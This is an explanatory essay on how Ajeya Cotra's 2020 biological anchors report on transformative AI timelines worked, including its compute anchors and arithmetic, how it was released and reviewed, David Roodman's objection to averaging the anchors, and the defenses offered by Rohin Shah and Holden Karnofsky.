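# How the 2020 biological anchors report on AI timelines was reviewed and received

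## What the 2020 report estimated and how it was released

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), often called "Bio Anchors", is a draft report on when artificial intelligence might transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra wrote it as a researcher at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds much of the work on AI safety. She used quantities from biology to guess how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of this, then estimated when a developer could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), called the report "the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s", though he no longer finds its central date plausible.

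Cotra set out to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, she defined this as economic growth becoming ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She preferred this concept to the more familiar "artificial general intelligence", a program that can do everything a human can, because a foundation cares about the effects. Under her definition, either one program or many could bring about the change.

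A definition that broad is hard to forecast directly, so as a proxy Cotra estimated when a developer could afford the computation to train a single model that would be transformative if many copies of it were put to work. TAI could come sooner if several specialized models were transformative together, or later if developers had the computation but lacked suitable training data.

Cotra traced forecasts of this kind to the 1990s and to writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, somewhere between 2010 and 2030. She thought they had left out the computation needed to find a program that would run a mind on such a computer. In machine learning, that search is the training run, and most of the report is an attempt to estimate how much computation it would take.

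### The computation needed in 2020

The report measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The notation 1e31 means 1 followed by 31 zeros, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP to train. Cotra treated it as the largest training run of 2019.

Cotra started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 1e15 FLOP per second, or a few operations each time a synapse fires. She guessed that a transformative model built in 2020 would need about ten times more. Human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts (she compared cameras with eyes), and she thought this outweighed the fact that the model could be somewhat less capable than a person.

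To get from running a model to training one, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person would process in one second, which is three or four words when reading. Cotra assumed that the number of data points grows roughly as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) raised to the power 0.8, a rate she based on theory and existing systems.

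Cotra illustrated the formula with a developer who wants a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. Learning a game takes a person about an hour, so each data point lasts 3,600 subjective seconds. She assumed a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with about 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. The scaling rule gives about 6e10 data points for a model that size, so training would take about 2e25 FLOP. At her 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that comes to $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a model that plays games.

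The middle term in the formula is the horizon length, which is how much experience a model needs before it learns whether it did well on one training example. A language model predicts the next word and gets feedback at once. A StarCraft program may have to finish a ten-minute game. In evolution, an animal has to live for years before it is clear whether it reproduced. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

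Her argument for long horizons was that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Standard training methods are far less efficient than that, so the model would have to be trained to acquire its own better way of learning. Evolution selected animals for this ability over generations that lasted months or years, so feedback in training might have to take as long. On the other hand, she noted that people can reward a model early for steps that usually lead to success later, that long chains of reasoning break down into short ones, and that skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. She leaned toward long horizons when she started the project and ended up unsure.

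Since no single comparison with biology settles the matter, Cotra used six, which she called anchors. Three rest on a neural network of roughly brain size and differ only in horizon length:

- In the short-horizon version a data point lasts between one second and about 17 minutes.
- In the medium-horizon version it lasts between 17 minutes and about 12 days.
- In the long-horizon version it lasts between 12 days and 32 years.

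The genome anchor also assumes brain-sized computation and a long horizon, but it assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, so training needs far less data.

Cotra calculated the lifetime and evolution anchors by counting computation directly, without the formula. For the lifetime anchor, a brain doing 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds (32 years) does a total of 1e24 FLOP. She raised this a thousandfold, partly because machine learning needs many more examples than a child does. She estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. For the evolution anchor, she assumed the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. With 1e21 of these worms alive at any moment for about 1e16 seconds, the total is 1e41 FLOP.

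| Anchor | 2020 median (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Most it can fall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 3 years | 100-fold | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 30% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 10% |
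| None is enough | – | – | – | 10% |

The short-horizon row is uncertain. Cotra wrote that its median would fall to about 3e29 by 2100, a smaller drop than the hundredfold one she allowed for. In a 2022 visual summary of the report, the research group Epoch AI put the starting median at about 1e32 and weighted the short horizon at 15% and the long horizon at 20%, instead of 20% and 15%. The figures in the table are Cotra's.

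Each median comes from a wide distribution, and the six distributions together cover about 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and gave less probability to those between 1e23 and 1e27. She reasoned that if a training run the size of AlphaStar's were enough, some company would already have done it, since that run cost only about $1 million. Her adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP.

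She set the weights by judgment, starting with the largest estimate and working down. She thought it about 90% likely that evolution's total computation or less would be enough, because machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognizing objects, with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. She thought it about 80% likely that the long-horizon estimate or less would be enough. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because every existing system needed far more practice than a person. She also gave the genome anchor little weight because nobody was building models with so few parameters for the computation they do. As a check, she tried equal weights, which left the median much the same but noticeably changed the odds for the next five or ten years. She told Filan in 2021 that almost all the criticism she had received was about the weights, and she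 thought that appropriate.

### From an amount of computation to a date

The requirements in the table are for 2020 methods, and better algorithms lower them. Cotra assumed that they would halve every two to three and a half years. This is slower than the 16 months that researchers had measured for image recognition, because nobody can yet tune their methods directly for a transformative task. She also capped the total improvement, with a higher cap where the starting requirement was higher.

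How much computation a developer can afford depends on its price and the developer's budget. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed the price would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. She expected budgets to jump between 2020 and 2025, then double every two years up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She based that limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US GDP in 2021 at $233 billion.

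In the short-horizon row, for example, the requirement starts at 1e31 FLOP in 2020 and halves every three years. A dollar buys 1e17 FLOP in 2020, and that amount doubles every two and a half years. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3e30 | 4e17 | $1 billion | 4e26 |
| 2030 | 1e30 | 1.6e18 | $6 billion | 9e27 |
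| 2035 | 3e29 | 6.4e18 | $32 billion | 2e29 |
| 2036 | 2.5e29 | 8.4e18 | $45 billion | 4e29 |

In 2025 the developer can buy only about 1/8,000 of the computation required. The gap closes during 2035, before the budget reaches its ceiling and at about the time the requirement falls to the 3e29 FLOP that Cotra gave for 2100. If algorithms never improved, the gap would close in about 2041. The date would also be somewhat later if the trends flattened gradually as they neared their limits.

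The example shows that an error in any one input changes the forecast date relatively little. While all three trends are running, the gap shrinks tenfold in a little under three years, so someone who starts from Epoch AI's 1e32 instead of 1e31 gets 2038 instead of 2035. An error in the growth rates has a larger effect because it compounds every year. Yet Cotra spent most of her time on the 2020 requirement and comparatively little on the trends, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*.

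By the same arithmetic, the lifetime median becomes affordable by about 2028, the genome and medium-horizon medians in the 2040s, and the long-horizon median in the 2060s. The evolution median remains unaffordable throughout the century because it is still 1e36 FLOP after the full 100,000-fold improvement, while $233 billion buys about 2e34 FLOP at the lowest price Cotra allowed.

### The headline results

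To get a probability for a given year, Cotra calculated the share of each anchor's distribution that fell within the amount of compute affordable that year, then took the weighted sum. For the case where none of the anchors was enough, she assumed that TAI would not arrive this century. Epoch AI gives the resulting probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The model's median year is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

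The year 2036 got special attention because Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written in 2016 that TAI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. The foundation was already acting on that guess and wanted to check it. Cotra told Filan that if she had found no plausible path to TAI within 30 years, the foundation would have moved toward slower and broader work, such as programs for high school students, and talked much less about AI.

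In her 2022 post *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra gave her results as a roughly 15% chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and said that both had been close to her overall view at the time of the report. (The same post moved her median to 2040.) The fourth part of the report has a slightly higher best guess for 2036, which *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reproduces as 18%, between a conservative 2% and an aggressive 45%. The lower figure of 15% fits Cotra's opinion that the model overstates the chance of TAI in the near term, because it leaves out regulation and other obstacles that could cause delay. She thought it understated the chance for later decades, since by then researchers would probably have found routes to TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

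Cotra produced the range from 2% to 45% by varying her own inputs within one framework. The range is a better indication of how confident she was in the 2036 figure than the figure itself.

### The release

Cotra did most of the work between May 2019, shortly after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, and July 2020, shortly after GPT-3 appeared. The project grew out of discussions with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, though she said the conclusions were her own and might not match theirs. She announced the report on 18 September 2020 in a short post on the website LessWrong, *Draft report on AI timelines*.

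The post linked to a shared folder containing the report, its appendices, a quantitative model written in Python, and spreadsheets with Cotra's best-guess, conservative and aggressive forecasts. The report was split into four documents so that it would load faster, and with the appendices it ran to more than 200 pages. Readers could enter their own numbers and see the resulting date. Ought, a nonprofit research lab, had also worked with Cotra to connect the model to Elicit, Ought's forecasting platform, so that people could compare their estimates of the inputs.

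Cotra presented the report as unfinished. She wrote that the numbers were "very much in flux", that she had not yet worked in all the feedback received since July, and that there might be errors. The conclusions did not represent Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". She also asked people not to share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth" way, for instance by posting its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter.

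Cotra kept the release small partly because the report was still a draft, and partly because some people in AI risk reduction whom she had consulted feared that publicity might encourage others to build powerful AI faster. She was not convinced that this risk outweighed the benefits of open discussion, but she respected their judgment.

The first readers therefore came from a few overlapping online communities. The post appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and AI risk, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum, which is for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. In December 2020 someone else copied it, with Cotra's permission, to the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of these readers already took seriously the possibility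 of TAI this century, and some of them chose careers or decided how to spend money on that basis. Cotra guessed that very few people outside these circles had heard of the report.

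## The reviews gathered by Open Philanthropy

Cotra later wrote that she had posted the draft "after an internal review process". She did not name the reviewers in her release post or mention any commissioned or paid reviews. She released the draft before she had finished responding to the people who had read it privately.

Cotra used some of the internal advice directly in her estimates. To estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation required, she supplemented the image-recognition measurements with a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which Cotra had decided not to examine in detail. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she explained that Paul Christiano knew the study's results and thought them consistent with a halving every 13 to 36 months. Christiano was well informed but hardly an independent check, since he was one of the two advisors whose discussions had started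 the project.

By September 2022, a shared folder held public reviews of the report, including one by David Roodman that was added that month. Outside readers had also written reviews, including Jennifer Lin, whose *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism.

Roodman is a researcher who had reviewed the evidence on subjects such as alcohol taxes and incarceration, mostly for Open Philanthropy. He wrote *Comments on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* in April 2020, five months before the report's release, though one bibliography dates it 2021. The review became public on 14 September 2022, six weeks after Cotra had moved her median to 2040. Most people who debated the report in its first two years had therefore not seen it.

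### Roodman's objection to averaging

Roodman's main criticism was of the report's "ecumenical approach", in which Cotra gave some weight to each of her anchors even though they contradict one another. If training takes 1e31 FLOP, it does not take 1e38. Roodman thought this approach was pragmatic and humble, but he argued that all the anchors in principle measure the same thing, and that averaging them discards the information that they should agree. Bayesian reasoning combines several uncertain measurements of one quantity by multiplying their probability distributions.

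The two procedures can give very different answers. Take two estimates of the computation needed, A and B, written as powers of ten, so that 30 stands for 1e30 FLOP. Both are normal distributions (bell curves). A has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 2, while B has a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them with equal weights means adding half the height of each curve at every point:

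p(x) = ½ p_A(x) + ½ p_B(x)

The result has one hump near 30 and another near 36. Its mean is 33, which lies in the dip between them.

Multiplying means taking the product of the two heights at every point, then rescaling so that the total probability is one:

p(x) ∝ p_A(x) × p_B(x)

For normal distributions the product is another normal distribution. Its mean is an average of the two original means, weighted by their precisions, where precision is one divided by the square of the standard deviation. A has a precision of 0.25 and B has a precision of 1, so:

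mean = (30 × 0.25 + 36 × 1) / (0.25 + 1) = 34.8

| | Averaging | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Two humps | One peak |
| Mean | 33 | 34.8 |
| Standard deviation | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Chance that 1e31 FLOP is enough | 35% | About 1 in 100,000 |

Roodman called it weird that the combined estimate can fall in the "no-man's-land" between two distributions that hardly overlap. He explained that the estimate centers on the least unlikely value given both measurements. Here 34.8 is 2.4 standard deviations above A's mean and 1.2 below B's.

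Even if the anchors do all measure one thing, applying this rule to them has two problems. The product is more precise than either of the original estimates, and it would be just as precise if their means were 60 orders of magnitude apart. With real instruments, a disagreement that large would suggest that one of them was broken. The rule also assumes independent errors, but five of Cotra's six anchors use the same estimate of the brain's computation, so multiplying them would count that estimate five times.

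Roodman offered the arithmetic mainly as a reason to look for the least implausible way of reconciling the anchors, in the hope of settling on a single framework. By contrast, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* expresses doubt that the report's arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much, even though the combined distribution already spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

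Multiplying the anchors instead of averaging them makes little difference to Cotra's median. If all six anchors are equally precise, their product centers on about 2e34 FLOP, close to the medium-horizon median of 3e34. Astral Codex Ten similarly notes that keeping only the middle anchor barely changes the model's estimates.

The effect on early dates is much larger. As an illustration, assume each anchor has a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude and a developer can afford 4e29 FLOP in 2036, as in the earlier example. With Cotra's weights and her rates of algorithmic progress, averaging gives about a 22% chance that this is enough, not far from her own 15% to 18%. Multiplying gives about 1%, even at the fastest of those rates. Open Philanthropy had wanted to check whether TAI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and on these assumptions the two procedures give opposite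 answers.

### Two levels of training

Roodman proposed a single framework that combines parts of several anchors and has two levels of training. At the lower level, a training run adjusts the parameters of one neural network through a huge number of small updates, which corresponds to what an animal learns as it grows up. The upper level is a search over hyperparameters, which are choices about the network's design and training that stay fixed during a run. AI researchers carry out this search when they try different designs, and evolution carried it out over many generations. Each step in the search is one complete training run at the lower level.

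On this view the lifetime and evolution anchors are no longer competing estimates. A lifetime of learning is one run, and evolution is the search made up of all the runs. The total computation is the computation per run multiplied by the number of runs. If one run took 1e28 FLOP, Cotra's lifetime median, and researchers had to try a thousand designs at full size (an invented figure), the total would be 1e31 FLOP, which is also her short-horizon median. The disagreement between those two anchors would then be about how many full-size runs it takes to find a good design.

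Cotra's report also contains both levels, but in different places. Her argument for long horizons, that a model might have to learn how to learn during training, puts the upper-level search inside one training run that uses a very large amount of computation. Her model represents the search that human researchers do as a steady fall in the computation required, and she did not count any computation for that search.

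According to an AI-generated abstract in the bibliography, Roodman's proposal added a variable called the effective horizon length, which is the amount of data needed to update the parameters effectively. The abstract also says he found that his framework could account for differences of several orders of magnitude between estimates.

### Whether the anchors are measurements or hypotheses

When the review appeared on the EA Forum, several readers disagreed with its objection to averaging. One argued that Cotra was estimating the chances that the first achievable TAI would look like A, like B, and so on. This reader said that multiplying the distributions for a short-horizon model and a long-horizon model makes no sense because they cannot both come first. The reader agreed that multiplying would be correct if the anchors were different sources of information about what TAI requires, and added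 that they might be missing something. Another reader suggested that Cotra's approach could be understood as Bayesian model averaging, a standard method in which a forecaster weights each rival model's predictions by that model's probability and adds them up.

A simpler case shows why averaging can be right. Suppose a visitor is coming either by plane, which takes about two hours, or by train, which takes about eight. Someone who does not know which one the visitor is taking should expect an arrival after either about two hours or about eight, and averaging the two distributions keeps both possibilities. Multiplying them could produce a confident forecast of five hours, when neither the plane nor the train arrives.

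Cotra's weights fit this reading. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's computation or less would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's or less would be. The difference equals the 10% weight she gave the evolution anchor. Subtracting the long-horizon anchor's 15% weight from the 80% leaves 65%, the combined weight of the four anchors below it. So an anchor's weight is roughly the chance that it is enough and no smaller anchor is. These cases are mutually exclusive, so adding their chances is correct. Cotra also set aside 10% for the possibility that no anchor is enough, which makes sense for a list of hypotheses but not for a set of measurements.

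This also addresses another reader's suggestion to take the earliest of the anchors' dates if passing any one threshold would be enough for TAI, and the latest if all were necessary. Cotra had in effect already chosen the earliest, because her weights refer to the anchor that requires the least compute among those that suffice.

The forum readers therefore seem to have been right about the averaging. Cotra kept the weighted sum in the version she released five months after Roodman wrote, and the exchange gave her no strong reason to drop it. Roodman's request for a better account of how the anchors relate to one another is harder to dismiss. One of his critics observed that Cotra could have adjusted the evolution anchor for how much more efficient human-directed training might be than evolution. She left it unadjusted and treated it as a soft upper bound. But if the compute for long-horizon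 training is not enough and evolution's total is, the requirement could lie anywhere between about 1e38 and 1e41 FLOP. Centering that case on 1e41 probably overstates the compute needed. To connect the two anchors as Roodman wanted, Cotra would have had to address the range between them.

### Carlsmith's report and later practice

Open Philanthropy made the review of another report much easier to follow. Joe Carlsmith, who had produced the estimate of the brain's computation for Cotra, also wrote *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, on whether AI systems might seek power over people with catastrophic results. The foundation asked for reviews, and Carlsmith posted links to those whose writers agreed, with some of his responses. The twelve listed reviewers, two of them anonymous, include Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was far more pessimistic than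 Carlsmith, and the philosophers David Thorstad and David Wallace. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

Carlsmith summarized each reviewer's probabilities and main objections in a public table. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment, with funding from Open Philanthropy, added reviews and forecasts from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. They completed almost the same survey as the earlier reviewers, with one extra question about the "multiple stage fallacy", the alleged mistake of making an outcome look improbable by splitting it into many steps and underestimating the probability of each.

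The table shows how far the reviewers disagreed and what their main objections were. That format suited Carlsmith's argument, which is a chain of steps with a probability for each. It could have suited Cotra's too, since readers could already enter their own numbers in her model. Instead, the responses to her report were scattered across blogs and forums. In July 2022 an EA Forum user compiled a list of them after not finding one elsewhere.

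In October 2024 Open Philanthropy published *Key writings on AI development from Open Philanthropy staff*, a guide that includes Cotra's report. The guide also includes a 2021 report by Tom Davidson on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, and that entry points to an appendix with reviews by economists and Davidson's exchanges with the skeptical ones. The entry on Cotra's report does not point to any reviews, though the guide links elsewhere to commentary by outside AI researchers. Cotra had written that her conclusions did not reflect an institutional view "yet". The guide's introduction states that Open Philanthropy has no institutional view on AI because its program staff often disagree.

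In April 2022, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy advised researchers studying large, uncertain questions to "share early, scrappy drafts" and to aim for a numerical answer even if they would have to revise it. His post, *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, lists Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports as examples of such research. He also wanted outside reviews of nearly final versions of reports he commissioned, possibly from experts with opposing views, and thought these reviews would be fairly easy to arrange if the reviewers were paid enough.

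One reader of the *Tips* post argued that researchers would do better to publish a series of short papers, since each could draw public criticism before anyone committed to a long report. Muehlhauser replied that this almost never works when different authors build on each other's short papers, because they lack the context and unwritten knowledge that a single author or team carries over from earlier work. But a long report is a much bigger request to make of a dozen reviewers. Cotra's was one of five reports in the foundation's series on TAI timelines that together came to about 1,185 pages with their appendices, while Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI was about 90.

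Later reports went through longer reviews before publication. In late 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, started a LessWrong discussion titled *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. One commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy's large AI investigations generally took more than a year and ended with a time-consuming round of expert review. Another had worked on Davidson's next report, which estimated how quickly AI would go from automating a small part of human mental work to automating all of it. This commenter wrote that Davidson had a basic model by December 2021, then spent a year adding features, responding to feedback and checking how robust the results were. Cotra, by comparison, had posted her draft about two months after finishing most of the writing.

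Davidson also gave his reviewers a standard set of questions. In one completed copy, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer had to state which sections they had read, summarize the central approach before criticizing it, explain how their conclusions differed from Davidson's, and propose changes to his sensitivity analysis. The reviewer also rated each objection's severity as high, medium or low.

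One of the high-severity objections was about averaging, and it was correct. Davidson had combined several lines of evidence about how much more training computation AI needs for the hardest valuable mental tasks than for the easiest. The reviewer pointed out that some of the evidence, such as comparisons of brain size between animals, could only show a minimum size for the gap. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least four, then it is at least four, and averaging the two to get three is wrong.

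The same reviewer also criticized Cotra's work, since Davidson had taken his estimate of the computation needed for human-level AI mostly from her. The reviewer did not trust "Cotra-style estimates" that compare brains with artificial networks, and would not have been surprised if a network with 1% as many connections as the cortex could do what the brain does.

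## The case for using the report as a starting point

Some readers based their own forecasts on the report despite disagreeing with parts of it. Two of them, Rohin Shah and Holden Karnofsky, also wrote summaries that later writers relied on. Shah, an AI safety researcher, edited the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, so he was defending his own foundation's work.

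### Shah's summary and forecast

Shah posted his summary as a comment under Cotra's announcement, and it ran in the newsletter in October 2020. He left out the graphs, in line with Cotra's request that people not share them widely. Scott Alexander drew on this summary and one by Karnofsky for his long essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

Shah's comment let people follow the report's main calculation without reading the report. Running a transformative model takes about 1e16 FLOP per second, which implies about 3e14 parameters and therefore about 1e13 data points. Multiplying 1e16 by 1e13 gives 1e29 FLOP for each second of horizon length. Shah pointed out that Cotra's distributions centered on 1e30, and suspected the difference arose because she had worked with whole distributions while he had multiplied medians. He also explained that an anchor's weight can be read as the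 probability that it is the cheapest route to a transformative model. This gave his readers an answer to Roodman's objection two years before the objection became public.

Shah called the report extremely thorough. He entered his own inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet and adopted the resulting graph, with a few modifications, as his timeline, which had a median of about 2055. He normally used quantitative models only to inform his intuitions.

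He disagreed with Cotra on four points:

- He ignored the genome anchor, because he doubted that a model with so few parameters would follow the same scaling rule as existing ones.
- He gave 30% to short horizons, 40% to medium and 10% to long, where Cotra had 20%, 30% and 15%. Even if a scientist needs a year to produce one data point, a working year of 2,000 hours is only about 7 million seconds. That is near the bottom of the long-horizon range, and he considered it a large overestimate.
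- He expected developers to spend less. If a project costs ten times as much as its final training run, a $1 billion run in 2025 means a $10 billion project, or about 40% of Google's annual research budget at the time.
- He thought Cotra had made too little allowance for other obstacles, such as making a model reliable enough to deploy and a possible public backlash. This alone would have moved her median from 2050 to 2055 or 2060.

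The change in weights makes the date earlier and the last two changes make it later, so Shah's date ended up close to Cotra's. He doubted her spending projection, but according to Astral Codex Ten, it was close to what companies went on to spend.

Shah later checked his preference for shorter horizons with a rough calculation. He estimated that for a task with a horizon ten million times longer than that of ordinary pretraining, a developer could cut the compute needed by a little over a factor of ten by training a larger model mostly on the short task. He called the calculation "super bogus" because it relied on constants measured by training a model on text and then on computer code. His timeline barely changed because he had already expected a reduction of about that size.

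### Karnofsky's argument from bounds

Karnofsky conceded much more than Shah did. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He thought developers would almost certainly not build TAI by training one enormous model by trial and error on very long tasks. He expected narrow AI systems to spread through the economy, attracting money and generating data, until some combination of them could automate enough research to be transformative. He also accepted that compute was probably not the only obstacle, and that a breakthrough in AI design could make TAI arrive much sooner than the model implied.

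For these reasons he thought it wrong to treat the report like a climate model, which is meant to include every major factor and produce a best guess. Cotra had left out factors that were "identifiable today and almost certain to be significant".

He kept an argument for an upper limit on the date of TAI. Suppose one way to build TAI would probably work but is absurdly expensive, and that it becomes affordable in a certain year. By then, developers will probably be able to use either that method or a cheaper one found in the meantime. That year is therefore a rough upper limit, even if nobody ever uses the expensive method. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) reprints a passage in which Cotra had made the same argument, writing that somebody might plausibly develop TAI through "that route or any cheaper route".

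Karnofsky combined this argument with his own judgment about everything the model omits. For each of three dates, he gave a probability and a range of other probabilities he could understand. He would struggle to follow the reasoning of someone whose estimate fell outside that range.

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
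| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

He arrived at the middle figure by asking how he would feel if 2060 came without TAI. He would be mildly surprised, which on most topics would mean a 60% to 65% probability of TAI by then. He lowered it to 50% because he thought people who predict something so unusual carry a burden of proof.

In his summary for general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky picked out two conclusions that depend on fewer of Cotra's estimates than his others do. The first was that developers would probably have models comparable in size to the human brain within about a decade. The second was that, over the century, they would go from having too little compute to run such a model to having as much as even quite cautious estimates called for. If data or algorithms then became the main obstacle, companies would have decades,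 and a strong financial incentive, to deal with it.

Karnofsky also valued the report because people could check its assumptions as AI developed. For example, if AI models seem more capable than animals with brains of a similar size, Cotra has probably overestimated how large a transformative model must be. Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, made this comparison with honeybees. He concluded that AI systems could apparently match the bees' most impressive abilities with about a thousandth of the compute. Karnofsky cautioned that a bee does a wider variety of things than the systems in the comparison.

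### How well the bounds hold up

The argument works only if at least one of the expensive methods can produce TAI and the projection of affordable compute is not too optimistic. The table below tests the projection using Cotra's median inputs. As in the earlier example, each trend runs at full speed until it reaches its limit. Shah's summary gives two more inputs: GDP grows by 3% a year, and compute becomes at most two million times cheaper.

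| Year | FLOP affordable | Long-horizon median | Evolution median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 4e29 | 4e35 | 4e38 |
| 2060 | 5e33 | 1e34 | 1e36 |
| 2100 | 5e35 | 1e34 | 1e36 |

In 2036 the most compute a developer can afford is a million times less than the long-horizon requirement, which is one reason Karnofsky did not expect TAI by then. By 2060 it is about half the requirement. By 2100 it is about half of even the evolution median, because compute has become about 30 times cheaper since 2060 and the economy, and with it the largest possible budget, has roughly tripled. This fits Karnofsky's remark that the evolution anchor alone gives about a 50% chance of TAI this century.

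However, Karnofsky also wrote that by 2100 developers would be able to afford as many computations as all animals in history had performed. On these inputs they would not, because Cotra put that total at 1e41 FLOP, about 200,000 times what the table allows. The evolution anchor comes within reach only because she assumed that better algorithms would cut the requirement 100,000-fold. Using the anchor as a safe upper limit therefore depends on that assumption.

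The bound for 2100 is more secure than the bound for 2060. If the price of compute halved every five years instead of every two and a half, with everything else unchanged, a developer in 2060 could afford about 2e31 FLOP. That is 500 times too little for the long-horizon median, though nearly enough for the medium-horizon one. In 2100 the developer could afford 1.6e34 FLOP, which still covers the long-horizon median. Karnofsky's claim about 2100 would therefore hold despite a large error in one of the main trends, but his claim about 2060 would hold only if shorter horizons are enough.

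The forecast's largest error so far has been to underestimate growth in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while the forecast implied 3.6-fold. Faster growth makes the expensive methods affordable sooner, so this error doesn't undermine an upper limit on the date.

The possibility that someone may find a cheaper method does undermine Karnofsky's view that nobody should put more than 50% on TAI by 2036. An expensive method that would work is a reason to think TAI will arrive by a certain date, but not a reason to think it won't arrive much earlier. He based the 50% ceiling on a separate judgment that every case he had heard for such an early date needed several uncertain things to go right. In the December 2025 discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*,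 he wrote that he now put the chance of TAI by about 2031 above 50%.

The other requirement, that one of the methods would work, is harder to test. A commenter on Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argued that suitable data and training environments might be a much bigger bottleneck than compute. Another reader answered that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend a tenth as much on data, enough to pay 2,000 trained people $100,000 a year for five years. The commenter replied that companies can buy data for tasks such as translation, where people know what to collect, but that perhaps nobody knows what data would teach the hardest tasks. The 10% probability Cotra gave to no anchor being enough partly covers this possibility. There is also a dispute over whether the compute used by evolution would be enough even in principle.

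Cotra treated her median as a rough central estimate, not an upper limit. Karnofsky's interpretation is easier to defend than hers because it is a weaker claim, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether TAI is 10 or 30 years away.

### Whether the other methods were worse

Shah and Karnofsky also defended the report by comparing it with other forecasting methods. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that he knew of only one other method that worked from facts and explicit assumptions, a statistical approach based on how long people have been trying to build AI. Otherwise, forecasters relied on their sense of how quickly AI was becoming more impressive. Readers with quite different timelines agreed that the report was the best available. Matthew Barnett, who wrote *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, called it the most useful he had seen, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who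 expected TAI much sooner, praised it even more highly.

Shah gave the bluntest version of this defense in the December 2025 discussion, after Yudkowsky had accused Open Philanthropy of having had bad timelines. Adapting Churchill's remark about democracy, he called the approach ["the worst form of timelines prediction, except all those other approaches"]. He accepted that Cotra's dates had been too late, which he blamed mainly on her leaving out the way AI would speed up AI research before TAI arrived. (Astral Codex Ten puts most of the error down to her estimate of algorithmic progress, and finds that AI's contribution to its own improvement has barely begun to matter.)

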